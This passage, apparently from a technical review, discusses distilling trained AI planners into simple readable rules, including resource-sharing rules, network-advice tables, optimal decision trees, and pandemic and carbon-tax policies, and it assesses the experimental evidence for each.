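The planner's offers were more equal when the pool was fuller. This alone is weak evidence that the planner was responding to pool size, because the pool is usually full when everyone has been returning a lot, and even proportional offers would then be fairly equal. Koster and colleagues therefore multiplied the pool size reported to the planner by between 0.1 and 6 and left its other inputs unchanged. When the reported pool was a tenth of the real one, the planner's offers were about as unequal as those of proportional sharing. The offers became more equal as the reported pool grew, which showed that the planner was responding to pool size itself.

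A player is excluded in any round where their offer drops below one unit. Under proportional sharing, exclusion is permanent. The planner excluded players often, but typically for only one to five rounds, and then made them a more generous offer.

The size of the planner's offer was most closely related to how much the player returned in the same round. Koster and colleagues think generous offers led people to return more. However, players can't return more than they receive, so this limit may explain part of the relationship.

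### The rule

Koster and colleagues turned the link between pool size and equality into a rule. It uses the same mixture of equal and proportional shares as before, but the weight on equal shares now depends on the pool:

w = (R/200)²².

Suppose that three players returned equal amounts in the last round and the fourth returned nothing. The rule then makes these offers.

| Pool | Weight on equal shares | Offer to the player who returned nothing | Offer to each of the others |
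|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 | 58.2 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 58.5 |
| 170 | 0.03 | 1.2 | 56.3 |
| 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 33.3 |

A 22nd power is awkward to work out by hand, but an official could use a table like this one.

The rule is close to proportional sharing until the pool is nearly full. Players can only return whole units, so a player offered less than one unit has to keep it. The rule doesn't offer a full unit to a player who returned nothing last time until the pool reaches about 169.

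How long a player stays excluded depends on whether the others return more than is needed to keep the pool steady. Suppose all four players receive 50 units in the first round. Three return 40 each and the fourth returns nothing, so the pool falls to 168. The fourth player is then offered 0.9 units, effectively excluding them, and the others receive 55.7 each. If the others return 45 each, the pool rises to 189 and the fourth player gets 13.6 units after missing a single round. But if they return only the 71% that keeps the pool steady, it stays near 167 and the fourth player remains excluded.

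The general form of the rule came from studying the planner, but Koster and colleagues chose its exponent through simulation. They tried 101 exponents, from less than 0.01 to about 148, in games with virtual players and kept the one that produced the highest surplus, not the one whose offers best matched the planner's. A high exponent did best because lower ones let players back in while the pool was still small, so the offers they received were too small for them to take a real part in the game.

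### Experiment 2: no detected difference

Experiment 2 assigned 40 groups to each of the planner, the rule and proportional sharing. This time, players received a written description of the manager. The planner and the rule both produced significantly more surplus than proportional sharing, and Koster and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. Groups under the rule had a lower Gini coefficient than groups under the planner (z = 3.67) or proportional sharing (z = 4.17).

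The study reports surplus mostly through rank tests, which compare the order of the groups' totals and not their averages. A z-score from such a test is hard to picture, but it can be turned into the chance that a random group under one policy out-earns a random group under the other. With m groups under one policy and n under the other, that chance is approximately

0.5 + z × √((m + n + 1)/(12mn)).

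| Comparison of surplus | Groups per policy | z | Chance that the first policy's group earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: planner and proportional | 40 | 3.25 | 71% |
| Experiment 2: planner and proportional | 40 | 2.90 | 69% |
| Experiment 2: rule and proportional | 40 | 2.52 | 66% |
| Experiment 3: retrained planner and rule | 80 | 2.35 | 61% |

With 40 groups per policy, a difference has to reach about 63% to be significant at the usual level. If the planner in Experiment 2 had truly been ahead of the rule by 61%, an experiment of that size would have detected it only about four times in ten. The result is therefore compatible with equal performance or with a modest loss from using the rule. Koster and colleagues did not run an equivalence test.

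### Experiment 3: a retrained planner

Koster and colleagues then trained new virtual players on 990 games, including games under the original planner and the rule, and used these players to train a new planner. In Experiment 3, 80 groups played under the new planner and 80 under the rule. Groups under the new planner earned more than those under the rule (z = 2.35) but again had higher inequality (z = 5.64).

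The comparison somewhat favours the planner. It had learned from newer virtual players, based on nearly twice as many games as the older ones, while the rule kept the exponent of 22 that the team had chosen using the older ones. A new search might have found a better exponent and narrowed the gap, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss comes from using a short rule and how much from using an outdated one.

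The planner might also have produced more equal outcomes if the designers had trained it to. In further simulations, they added a penalty for inequality to the new planner's training. Larger penalties reduced both inequality and surplus. Whether the rule is better than these planners depends on how much surplus someone would give up for a more equal division.

### How much of the advantage did the rule keep?

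Neither the article nor its supplement gives the average surplus for each policy, so we can't compute retained advantage from them. The percentages in the table above can't replace those averages, because a policy that beats another in 61% of comparisons could do so by a few units or by several hundred.

The game records are public, so it should be possible to calculate the ratio from the raw data. Experiment 2 is the best source because it's the only experiment that includes the rule, a planner and proportional sharing. Experiment 3 had no proportional groups, and a baseline from another experiment would bring in different players and possibly different instructions. Even in Experiment 2, the interval around the ratio would probably be wide because there were only 40 groups per policy.

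### Which behaviours did the rule reproduce?

A chart of how unequal the offers were at each pool size showed little difference between the rule and the original planner. The rule's exclusions were also mostly short. But these are overall patterns, and two policies could exclude the same number of players for the same length of time while choosing different players in different rounds.

Koster and colleagues found one clear difference of this kind. The planner sometimes excluded players who had just returned a sizeable amount. The rule can't do this if the manager has been handing out the whole pool. When the pool is below its maximum, a player's proportional share is 1.4 times what they returned, and the rule mixes that with a quarter of the pool. Anyone who returned at least one unit therefore gets at least one unit back, unless the pool is nearly empty. When the pool is at its maximum,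 everyone gets 50.

The planner can also leave part of the pool in the field and use its memory of earlier rounds, while the rule hands out everything and uses information from only the previous round. Memory seems to have mattered little, since a planner without it, tested on 40 groups in Experiment 1, was only slightly less effective than the one with memory.

Koster and colleagues conclude that the key feature of a successful policy is how equality varies with the pool. The rule's success is good evidence that this feature matters a lot, since little else distinguishes the rule from proportional sharing. The evidence that nothing else matters is weaker, because the retrained planner earned more.

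The paper doesn't report action fidelity, meaning how closely the rule's offers match the planner's in the same situation. This would be simple to measure because the planner always makes the same offers after the same history. An analyst could replay the recorded games and count the units that would have to move between players to turn the rule's offers into the planner's.

Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) studied a related game in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*. Fifty simulated people on a network share overlapping pools with their neighbours and tend to copy neighbours who are earning more. Three simple policies guided the planner early in its training: equal sharing, proportional sharing, and Koster and colleagues' rule with an exponent of 13. Seven of eight training runs reached more than 90% cooperation with all three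 policies as guides, but none did without Koster and colleagues' rule.

Oin and colleagues then fitted a simple policy to the trained planner's actions, whereas Koster and colleagues had chosen their exponent by surplus. The fitted policy mixes equal sharing, proportional sharing and a share for the person at the centre of each pool. The three weights depend on the average wealth of the pool's members, which the researchers divided into 14 bands. On a network where every pool has five members, moving about 1.7% of a pool would on average turn the fitted policy's division into the planner's. In the poorest band, about 17.5% would have to move. Mistakes may matter most in this band, because people with too few resources can no longer contribute. In some of the richest bands, equal and proportional shares are nearly identical, so a close match there is less impressive.

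This policy performed about as well as the planner on the regular network but worse on irregular ones. A longer version, with weights that also depend on how many neighbours a person has, kept cooperation high on new networks over 20,000 steps. Under the planner, which had trained on runs of 200 steps, cooperation declined on two of the four network types. However, the simulated people all followed the same fixed formula for copying their neighbours. These policies have therefore been measured for action fidelity but not tested with people, whereas Koster and colleagues' rule has been tested with people but not measured for action fidelity.

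### Did players like the rule or the explanation?

After Experiments 2 and 3, players rated their manager on a five-point scale. The rule scored higher than the planner on fairness, ease of understanding, encouraging cooperation and players' willingness to play with it again. Each player played with and rated only one manager, so these comparisons are between different groups of people.

The two sets of players had also read different descriptions of the manager. Koster and colleagues told the rule's players that the manager would tend to give to everyone when the field had many flowers, and to give more to those who had returned the most when it had few. They told the planner's players only its goal, which was for everyone to make "the maximum amount of money possible", and deliberately made this description less informative. The higher ratings could therefore come from the rule, the clearer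 description or both.

The rating for ease of understanding is the most obviously affected, but the fairness rating could be too. A player who receives nothing for three rounds may accept this if the instructions explained why it happens, and may otherwise think it arbitrary. But the planner sometimes excluded players who had just returned a lot, and those players might have called that unfair even with a full explanation.

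The description of the rule was also rather loose. People heard that the manager is less generous when there are few flowers. Few would guess from this that someone who returned nothing gets only 4.4 units at a pool of 180, when the field is 90% full. The ratings show that people liked playing under the rule as described, but not that they understood the formula or would have approved of it.

The description might also have changed how people played. Knowing that a full field benefits everyone could encourage players to fill it, or to free ride, since a full field also rewards those who return nothing. Some evidence suggests that the overall effect on surplus was small. The virtual players were trained on data from people who received no such descriptions, and simulations with them still predicted that the rule and the planner would perform about equally well in Experiment 2.

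Experiment 4 also suggests that explaining a poor policy clearly isn't enough to make it work well. Groups played three games in a row, under either the retrained planner or proportional sharing. Koster and colleagues told the proportional groups that they could sustain the pool if everyone kept 29% of each offer. These groups still earned less than the planner groups in all three games, and their surplus fell from the first game to the third while the planner groups' surplus rose. The experiment didn't include the rule, so it is unknown whether experienced players would learn to exploit the rule's generous offers when the pool is full.

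Separating the effect of the rule from the effect of its description would require four sets of groups. Two would play under the rule and two under the planner. For each manager, one set would read only the goal and the other would read how the manager tends to behave. The planner's description could mention that it shares more equally when the field is full and sometimes gives a player nothing for a few rounds. If this description raised the planner's ratings to match the rule's, the preference in Experiments 2 and 3 would have been mostly for the explanation.

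## Can a table of probabilities reproduce a network planner's effect on cooperation?

A short table of probabilities sustained cooperation about as well as the trained planner it imitated, as far as 27 groups of people can show. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) report the experiment in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*. Like Koster and colleagues, who tested a simple rule in the shared-resource game, McKee and colleagues tested whether their table worked. They then built two more planners to test a rival explanation of why it worked.

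### Sixteen players and their links

Sixteen people play on a network in which some pairs have a link. In each round, a player either cooperates with all of their neighbours or defects from all of them. Cooperating costs the player 0.05 units of money per neighbour and gives each neighbour 0.10. A player with k neighbours, m of whom cooperate, therefore earns

0.10m − 0.05k by cooperating, or 0.10m by defecting.

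Defecting always pays 0.05k more in that round. But if everyone defects, nobody earns anything, while if everyone cooperates, each player earns 0.05k.

After each round, the planner sees who has a link with whom and what everyone just chose. It then recommends links to make or break, and the players can refuse. A link between two cooperators earns each of them 0.05 per round, and a link between two defectors earns nothing. A link between a cooperator and a defector costs the cooperator 0.05 and gives the defector 0.10. These mixed links are the hard case for a planner because they raise the group's total earnings at the cooperator's expense.

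The game lasts 15 rounds, but the players don't know this. They play for real money.

### Training on simulated players

McKee and colleagues fitted their simulated players to the choices of 560 people who had played under three simpler planners. Each simulated player has a fixed disposition θ, drawn at random, which alone determines its chance of cooperating in the first round. After that, the chance is

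P(cooperate) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), with z = β₀ + β₁ × neighbours + β₂ × cooperating neighbours + β₃ × share of neighbours cooperating + θ.

All simulated players share the same β values, which are four fixed probabilities of accepting advice. Which one applies depends on whether the advice is to make or break a link and whether the other player has just cooperated. The simulated players have no memory, so they can't retaliate for a lost link.

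The planner is a graph neural network, which takes the players and their links as input, and it has no memory of earlier rounds. Its reward combined the players' money with a measure of how good its recommendations were. The team trained it 30 times from different random starting points, for up to 50 million simulated rounds each. The repeats reached similar policies, so the strategy is unlikely to be an accident of one starting point. But all 30 planners learned from the same simulated players, so they could all have learned the same behaviour from a flaw in how those players were modelled.

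One of the 30 then advised groups of real people. The other groups in the main experiment had a network that never changed, got random advice to switch 30% of all possible links on or off each round, or got advice from a clustering planner. The clustering planner separated defectors from cooperators, linked cooperators to each other, and gave random advice on another 5% of possible links. Cooperation started at an average of 69.5%.

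| Planner | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random advice | 13 | 57.0% |
| Clustering of cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 13 | 77.7% |

Cooperation rose only under the trained planner. The clustering planner, a simple rule that needed no training, still achieved about half of the trained planner's lead over the fixed network.

### Keeping defectors connected

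Previous research had suggested that a good planner would isolate defectors. Melamed, Harrell and Simpson (2018), in *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, describe how networks help when conditional cooperators can separate themselves from people who would exploit them. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, used a game with the same payoffs and added 16 simple programs, or bots, to each group of 16 people. Each bot offered one person a chance to change a link. Cooperation fell from 69.9% to 31.7% when the bots offered only new links with cooperators, and rose from 60.4% to 79.4% when they offered only to cut links with defectors.

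McKee and colleagues' planner did something else. These are its average rates of advice in the games with people.

| Pair | Advised a link if there was none | Advised breaking an existing link |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 99% | 3% |
| One cooperator, one defector | 58% | 50% |
| Two defectors | 0% | 100% |

The planner's treatment of mixed pairs changed during the game, which the averages don't show. Early on, it often linked defectors to cooperators. Later it did this less and broke more of the mixed links. The average defector received 1.4 recommendations to link with a cooperator in each of the first four rounds, and 0.9 in each of the last four.

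The resulting networks had a well-connected core, where 96.7% of players were cooperators, and a sparser edge, where most were defectors. By the end, cooperators had about six more neighbours than defectors. A typical defector had only a few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators.

Such a neighbourhood makes it cheaper to start cooperating, because cooperating costs 0.15 per round with 3 neighbours and 0.60 with 12. Shirado and Christakis found that people were less likely to cooperate when they had more neighbours, and more likely when more of those neighbours cooperated. The formula for the simulated players includes the same variables, so the planner could have learned these effects.

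The designers were also surprised that, on average, defectors never earned less than cooperators under the trained planner. For example, a defector with 4 neighbours who all cooperate would earn 0.40, while a cooperator with 12 neighbours, 9 of whom cooperate, would earn only 0.30. Short-term earnings therefore can't fully explain why people cooperated. McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness and conformity played a part, but they didn't test either.

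The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Shirado and Christakis's conciliatory bots never suggested breaking a link, whereas the trained planner broke up pairs of defectors from the start and more and more mixed pairs later. Shirado and Christakis's isolating bots ended at 79.4% cooperation, far above the 61.2% of the clustering planner that McKee and colleagues based on the same idea. The earlier games lasted 30 rounds and changed links differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they give reason to doubt that conciliation beats every form of isolation.

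### From the planner to a table

People may want to understand how a planner works before they let it influence who meets whom. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that opaque algorithms that shape human contact could have unintended side effects, such as the polarised opinions found on social media. McKee and colleagues also wanted to know whether the conciliatory pattern was enough to explain the planner's success, or whether the planner was also doing something they hadn't noticed.

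They therefore wrote the pattern down as a new planner, the "encouragement planner". For each pair, it uses only the two players' last choices and the round number to find the probability of recommending a change. If a cooperator and a defector are linked, the probability of advising them to break the link is 4.8% in round 1 and 72.2% in the last round. The planner needs at most 90 probabilities, because there are three kinds of pair, each either linked or unlinked, and 15 rounds. A person could apply it with a printed table and a random-number generator, but this would be slow because 16 players form 120 pairs.

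The table does not account for how many neighbours a player has, what those neighbours chose, how much anyone has earned or what happened before the last round. It also treats each pair separately. Suppose that near the end of the game, a defector has five neighbours, all cooperators, and the table has a 72.2% chance of recommending that each link be broken. There is a 20% chance that it recommends breaking all five, which would leave the defector with no neighbours if the players agree. A planner that sees the whole network can choose to keep one or two of those links.

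The trained planner may have become stricter over time because the network had filled up or because the remaining defectors were the most stubborn, not because of the round number itself. A table based on rounds works in a 15-round game with the same players throughout, because these changes happen together as the rounds pass. But the table has no entries beyond round 15, and if a newcomer joined in round 14 and defected once, it would treat them as strictly as someone who had defected all along.

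### How often would the two planners agree?

McKee and colleagues compare the effects of the two planners but not their advice on each pair, though their counts can be used to estimate roughly how often that advice would match. The trained planner had 23,400 opportunities to recommend a change, one for each of 120 pairs in 15 rounds of 13 games. Because both planners choose at random, a table using the trained planner's average rates, shown above, would match its advice on only 50% of existing mixed links, but on 94% of existing links between cooperators. Weighting each kind of pair by how often it occurred gives an action fidelity of about 80%. The real table's probabilities change from round to round, which would raise this somewhat.

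A planner that never recommends anything would agree with the trained planner about 71% of the time, because most pairs were cooperators who already had a link and needed no advice. Such a planner leaves the network fixed, and cooperation fell to 42.8% when the network was fixed. The table's nine additional points of agreement include most of the decisions that matter for cooperation.

### What 27 groups can rule out

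The encouragement planner advised 224 people in 14 groups. Cooperation rose over the game, and McKee and colleagues detected no difference between these groups and the 13 groups advised by the trained planner (z = −0.3).

The statistical model estimates a slope for each planner, which is the change per round in the log-odds of cooperating (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of cooperating to the chance of defecting). The slope was 0.04 for both planners, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.07 for the trained planner and from 0.00 to 0.06 for the table. Together, the two intervals imply that the table's slope could be anywhere from about 0.05 below the trained planner's to about 0.04 above it.

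Slopes are easier to interpret when converted to final cooperation rates. The trained planner's slope was 0.28 higher than the fixed network's and its final cooperation rate was 35 points higher, or about 1.2 points for each 0.01 of slope. By this rough conversion, the data are compatible with the table lowering cooperation by up to 6 points or raising it by up to 5. They rule out a fall to the level of the clustering planner, whose slope was 0.11 lower.

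If the slope really is 0.05 lower, the table keeps about 82% of the trained planner's advantage over a fixed network, but only about 55% of its advantage over the clustering rule. Someone who already knew the clustering rule would want a larger experiment before concluding that the table loses almost nothing.

The true uncertainty may be greater, because players in the same group influence each other. The statistical model accounts for differences between groups, but if it lets only their level of cooperation vary and not the trend, the intervals are too narrow. The team also designed the table after seeing how the trained planner advised people, so they compared groups from different stages of the project instead of randomly assigning people to the two planners.

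Equal cooperation doesn't guarantee equal earnings. If everyone cooperates, players with 12 neighbours earn three times as much as players with 4. The planner's training reward included money, so a full measure of how much of the planner's advantage the table retains would compare earnings too. The game records are public, so anyone could make that comparison.

### Was it only the number of links?

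Both the trained planner and the table produced unusually dense networks. Under the trained planner, about 77% of all pairs were linked when it gave its advice, and in several groups everyone became linked to everyone else. People may have cooperated just because they had more contact, regardless of how defectors were treated. The table's success doesn't rule this out, because the table reproduced both the density and the conciliatory advice.

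Altering a rule can show which of two explanations for its effect is correct. Suppose the village rule that gives 40 coins to the poorest household produces more meals than equal shares. The extra meals may come from helping the poorest, or any unequal division might produce them. The villagers can test this by giving 40 coins to a household chosen at random each year. If the extra meals remain, helping the poorest wasn't the cause.

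McKee and colleagues' "neutral" planner works the same way. It was designed to match the number of links under the trained planner in each round, regardless of the players' choices. A second control planner aimed for as many links as possible. If density were the cause, cooperation should have stayed high under both. The table shows the slopes for all seven planners in the study.

| Planner | Groups | Advice depends on choices | Slope of cooperation |
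|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 13 | Yes | +0.04 |
| Encouragement table | 14 | Yes | +0.04 |
| Clustering | 11 | Yes | −0.07 |
| Random advice | 13 | No | −0.13 |
| Neutral, similar density | 12 | No | −0.17 |
| Fixed network | 11 | No | −0.24 |
| Maximum density | 13 | No | −0.51 |

Cooperation fell under both control planners, and fell fastest in the densest networks. This may be because cooperating in a fully connected group costs 0.75 per round, and a player can't avoid anyone who defects.

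The neutral planner's densities may not have matched the trained planner's exactly. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (t = −1.93), but would have been close to the usual threshold without it. A small mismatch is unlikely to explain such a large difference in cooperation, especially since the planner whose density was well above the trained planner's did worst.

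The table reproduced most of the planner's effect using only people's choices and the round number. The neutral planner placed a similar number of links without regard to choices, and that was not enough to produce the effect. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that the planner succeeded because it responded to how people behaved, which the table's matching performance alone could not show.

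### Which part of the advice mattered?

The evidence that it succeeded by being conciliatory is weaker. When McKee and colleagues removed the dependence on choices, they removed three things at once: linking cooperators to each other, breaking up pairs of defectors, and going easy on mixed pairs early in the game. Any of these could account for most of the difference. The clustering planner doesn't settle the question, because it differs from the table in several ways, such as leaving links between defectors in place.

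Changing one part of the table at a time would be more informative, so each experiment proposed below would keep all the other entries the same.

| Change to the table | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Always advise breaking mixed links, and never advise making them | Whether defectors need contact with cooperators |
| Use the average rates for mixed pairs in every round | Whether the change over time matters |
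| Reverse the order of the rounds for mixed pairs | Whether leniency has to come first |
| Stop advising defectors to break links with each other | Whether breaking up defectors is doing the work |

It is particularly unclear how the order of the rounds affects cooperation. In another experiment by Shirado and Christakis, a single bot raised cooperation by first helping people leave defectors and later mostly offering new links. This looks like the reverse of the trained planner's strategy, but the bot offered new links only to cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated, so it enlarged groups of cooperators rather than bringing defectors back in. Neither study tested the same advice in two different orders.

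Some of these changes would also alter the number of links, and those would each need their own density control. Such experiments are easy to set up with a table because an analyst can change one row and leave the rest alone. It is much harder to change one behaviour in a trained network without affecting others.

### Later work

No one seems to have published a replication with new groups of people or tested the table on a larger network. The table could be applied to a network of any size, since it needs only two choices and the number of the round, but ignoring the rest of the network may do more harm in groups larger or smaller than 16.

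Oin and colleagues had this problem in their simulations of shared pools and solved it by adding each person's number of neighbours to their fitted policy. In one kind of irregular network, some people had 2 neighbours and others as many as 19. At some levels of wealth, the planner let people with few neighbours keep more of their own pool. It divided the pools around the best-connected people more equally when those pools' members were rich. With the number of neighbours added, the fitted policy had a Gini coefficient of 0.28 on this network, about the same as equal sharing would produce if everyone cooperated. The simulated people couldn't refuse a share or choose their neighbours, so the study doesn't show that the encouragement table would fail on such a network, but it does suggest adding the number of neighbours to the table before trying it on one.

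## What changes when the simple rule is optimised directly instead of distilled?

Instead of distilling an optimised policy, an analyst can choose a readable form, such as a tree with at most seven questions or a tax formula with two coefficients, and have a program search for the version with the highest return in the simulator. Some of the formula searches described earlier worked this way, and the formulas they found usually beat those fitted to a network's actions.

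The drawback, as noted earlier, is that there may then be no trained network to compare the rule with.

### When copying helps and when it misleads

Optimising a rule directly means learning from a single return for each simulated run, instead of from a teacher that gives the right action in every situation. Suppose a planner makes ten yes-or-no decisions and the town gains only if all ten are right. A program that scores whole sequences sees no gain from 1,023 of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, whereas one run by the teacher reveals all ten answers. Most simulators give partial credit, which makes direct search easier, but the return still doesn't show which decisions raised it.

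Copying the teacher becomes risky when no rule of the chosen form can reproduce everything it does. In an invented example, a town faces a new outbreak. Restricting gatherings in week one ends the outbreak and gives a return of 7. If the town stays open, the outbreak is equally likely to be mild or severe, and the town chooses again in week two.

| Situation in week two | Return if open | Return if restricted |
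|---|---|---|
| Mild outbreak | 12 | 4 |
| Severe outbreak | 0 | 8 |

The optimised policy stays open in week one, then stays open if the outbreak is mild and restricts if it is severe. Its average return is (12 + 8)/2 = 10. But the town wants a calendar that fixes each week's action in advance. The table shows how often each calendar matches the optimised policy in the situations that arise under that policy.

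| Calendar | Agreement | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Open, then open | 75% | 6 |
| Open, then restrict | 75% | 6 |
| Restrict, then either action | 25% | 7 |

The two rules that copy the teacher most closely stay open in week one, and both return less than the calendar that restricts in that week. DAgger wouldn't correct this, because the teacher always chooses "open" in week one.

VIPER's weights wouldn't correct it either, because they come from returns that assume the teacher chooses every action after the first. On that assumption, opening in week one is worth 10 and restricting is worth 7, so restricting seems to lose 3. But the calendar rule will still set the action in week two and will be wrong half the time, so opening is worth only 6. Opening in week one is the better choice only if the rule can also match the teacher's action in week two.

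One compromise is to copy the policy first and then adjust the copy to raise its return. If the town starts from "open, then restrict" and tries changing each entry in turn, it finds the better calendar within two trials. Koster and colleagues similarly took the form of their resource-sharing rule from the planner, then chose its exponent according to the surplus it produced.

### The best possible tree in a small problem

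In small problems, a computer can find a tree of a given size and prove that no other tree of that size is better. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) does this with a method called OMDT and compares the results with VIPER's.

OMDT needs a complete list of situations and the probability of every move between them. Its main unknowns are the numbers x(s, a), which measure how often the planner takes action a in situation s, with later occasions counting for less. The program maximises

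Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a),

where r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. Each situation also has to satisfy

Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a) · P(s | s′, a).

Here p₀(s) is the probability that a run starts in s, P(s | s′, a) is the probability that action a leads from s′ to s, and γ is the discount factor. The equation ensures that the planner leaves each situation as often as it arrives there.

With only these equations, the solution is the best policy, however complex. Vos and Verwer add yes-or-no unknowns that describe a tree of questions. Each question compares one variable with one threshold, each final branch has one action, and x(s, a) must be zero unless the tree takes action a in situation s. In the town, a calendar that restricts in week one gives both week-two situations a frequency of zero, so its week-two entry doesn't affect its score.

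Standard software for such problems splits the possible trees into groups and calculates an upper limit on the return in each group. It discards a group once the limit falls below the return of a tree it has already found. If the software finishes, it has proved that its tree is the best.

Vos and Verwer tested trees of depth three (at most seven questions) on 13 problems, with up to two hours for each run. VIPER built trees of the same depth by copying an exactly optimal teacher. In the results below, 0 is the return from random choices and 1 is the return of the best unrestricted policy. Each score is therefore a retained advantage measured against random choice, which is a very weak baseline.

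| Problem | Situations | VIPER | OMDT | Proved optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Traffic lights | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Frozen lake, 4×4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | Yes |
| Frozen lake, 8×8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Frozen lake, 12×12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | No |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | No |

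Over all 13 problems, OMDT did better than VIPER on eight, equally well on three and worse on two, one of them by only 0.01. It proved its tree optimal on seven.

Those proofs let us split a loss into two parts. On the smallest frozen lake, the best tree of this size scores 0.96, so the size limit accounts for 0.04 of the loss. VIPER's tree scores another 0.29 lower because VIPER did not find that best tree.

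The largest lake shows one way this happens. The agent has to cross a grid of ice without falling into holes, and it often slips sideways. The teacher frequently passes through the right-hand side, so VIPER used some of its tree's few branches to choose moves there. The tree itself never reached that side, and it fell into holes on the left because it had too few remaining branches to avoid them.

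VIPER fails on XOR for a different reason. The correct action depends on two coordinates in combination, so neither is much use alone. VIPER builds its trees with CART, which picks one question at a time and so has no good first question. OMDT's tree achieved the full return at the same depth, so a tree of that size could have copied the teacher almost perfectly. Comparing OMDT with VIPER therefore mixes the effect of imitation with the effect of choosing questions one at a time. An exact search for the tree that most closely copies the teacher would separate the two effects.

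Copying an optimal policy exactly can also make a tree much larger than it needs to be. In a navigation problem on a 5×5×5 grid, dtcontrol, a program that makes such exact copies, produced a tree with 68 questions. OMDT's tree had seven and achieved the same return.

OMDT's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. For tic-tac-toe, OMDT had to solve for 61,239 unknowns under 218,175 constraints, and after two hours its tree still performed far worse than the one VIPER had built in 21 seconds. The village fund has over a billion situations, too many for OMDT to handle. Researchers who optimise readable rules in social simulators therefore use approximate searches, which can't prove that no better rule of the same form exists.

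### Pandemic rules for 51 jurisdictions

Trott and colleagues trained their readable policies in a pandemic simulator that covers the 50 US states, Washington, D.C., and the federal government. Each state and Washington, D.C., chooses one of ten levels of restriction and can change it at most once every 28 days. Every 90 days, the federal government chooses one of 20 levels of direct payment to residents, up to about $55 per person per day. Tighter restrictions raise unemployment and, after 29 days, slow the spread of infection. Each government's welfare is a weighted sum of a health index, based on deaths, and an economic index, based on output.

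In the weighted-sum policies described earlier, the probability that jurisdiction i chooses level j is

P(j) = exp(bᵢⱼ + Σₖ Wₖⱼ oₖ) / Z.

Here oₖ is an observed quantity and Wₖⱼ is its weight for level j. The weights are the same for all jurisdictions. The number bᵢⱼ is jurisdiction i's own leaning towards level j, and Z makes the ten probabilities add up to 1. Trott and colleagues call the policies log-linear because the logarithm of each probability is a weighted sum, apart from the constant that Z contributes.

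A policy of this form can still contain many numbers. The leanings alone come to 51 × 10 = 510, although a state official would need only ten of them, along with about a hundred shared weights. The federal policy uses data from all 51 jurisdictions. If each input has its own weight for each of the 20 payment levels, the policy contains about 10,000 weights, too many to work through by hand. Trott and colleagues display the weights of the state policies but not those of the federal one.

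In simulations of both the learned and the real policies from March 2020 to April 2021, the learned policies restricted more at the start and loosened sooner. They led to fewer deaths and higher average unemployment. Federal welfare rose by 4.7%, as mentioned earlier, and welfare rose in 33 of the 51 jurisdictions.

Federal payments partly explain why the other 18 didn't gain. These payments totalled $630 billion under the real policies but averaged $35 billion under the learned ones. The simulator counts a payment as income for a state and as a cost to the federal government, so cutting payments raises federal welfare partly at the states' expense.

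The comparison gives the learned policies an advantage because Trott and colleagues fitted the simulator to data from all of 2020, which officials didn't have in March of that year. It also gives the real policies an advantage, because Trott and colleagues didn't know how much weight each government put on health and so inferred the weight that made its actual decisions look best.

The readable weights exposed a strong dependence on elapsed time, which two features of the simulator would reward. Vaccination begins on the same date in every run, so the day number indicates when vaccines will arrive, which officials couldn't have known at the start of the pandemic. And because restrictions take 29 days to affect infections, those imposed in the last month of a run raise unemployment without preventing any deaths that count towards the score. Trott and colleagues suggest that a practitioner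 might retrain the policies without the day number. This would show how much of the welfare gain depends on it, but they report no such test.

They also didn't train an unrestricted neural policy in this simulator, so they didn't measure how much welfare the simple rule gave up. The log-linear policies achieved 98% of a network's gain if the network could have raised federal welfare by 4.8%, and 47% if it could have raised it by 10%.

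### What two more variables add to a carbon tax

Comparing readable rules of different lengths can partly substitute for the missing network. *Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules* (Kübler, Scheidegger and Surbek, 2025) makes this comparison in a simulated world economy over about 150 years. Twelve generations are alive at any time, and a new one enters every five years. Emissions warm the climate and reduce output. Chance affects both the amount of carbon emitted in production and the tipping point, which is the temperature beyond which damage rises steeply.

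Households in this economy change their savings in response to the tax, so an ordinary search would have to recompute their behaviour for every new rule. Kübler and colleagues avoid this in three steps.

1. They train a neural network to predict how much each generation saves. Its inputs include the coefficients of the tax rule as well as the state of the economy and climate, so a single network covers every rule in the chosen family.
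2. They select about 500 sets of coefficients, simulate 10,000 possible futures for each set and record the average welfare. To these results they fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates welfare for untried coefficients from the results for similar ones. This model is the surrogate of welfare. About 450 of the sets are random, and the program picks the rest where a new result would be most informative.
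3. They search the surrogate for the best coefficients, which typically takes less than a second, and then simulate the economy under the winning rule.

The neural network describes the households, while the planner is a list of at most 16 coefficients. The method is feasible because this list is so short. A neural-network planner would add thousands of inputs in step 1 and make step 2 infeasible. The whole procedure takes hours on a laptop. In the lecture notes *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, Scheidegger (2026) recommends surrogates of this kind for designing constrained policies in general, because the alternative is to solve the full model thousands of times.

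Kübler and colleagues tested only linear tax rules. They measured welfare gains relative to an economy with no carbon tax, expressing each gain as the percentage rise in consumption that would be equally valuable.

| Variables in the tax rule | Sharing of the revenue | May any generation lose? | Welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative emissions | Fixed in advance, with more for the young | Yes | 1.6% |
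| Cumulative emissions | Optimised | No | 0.42% |
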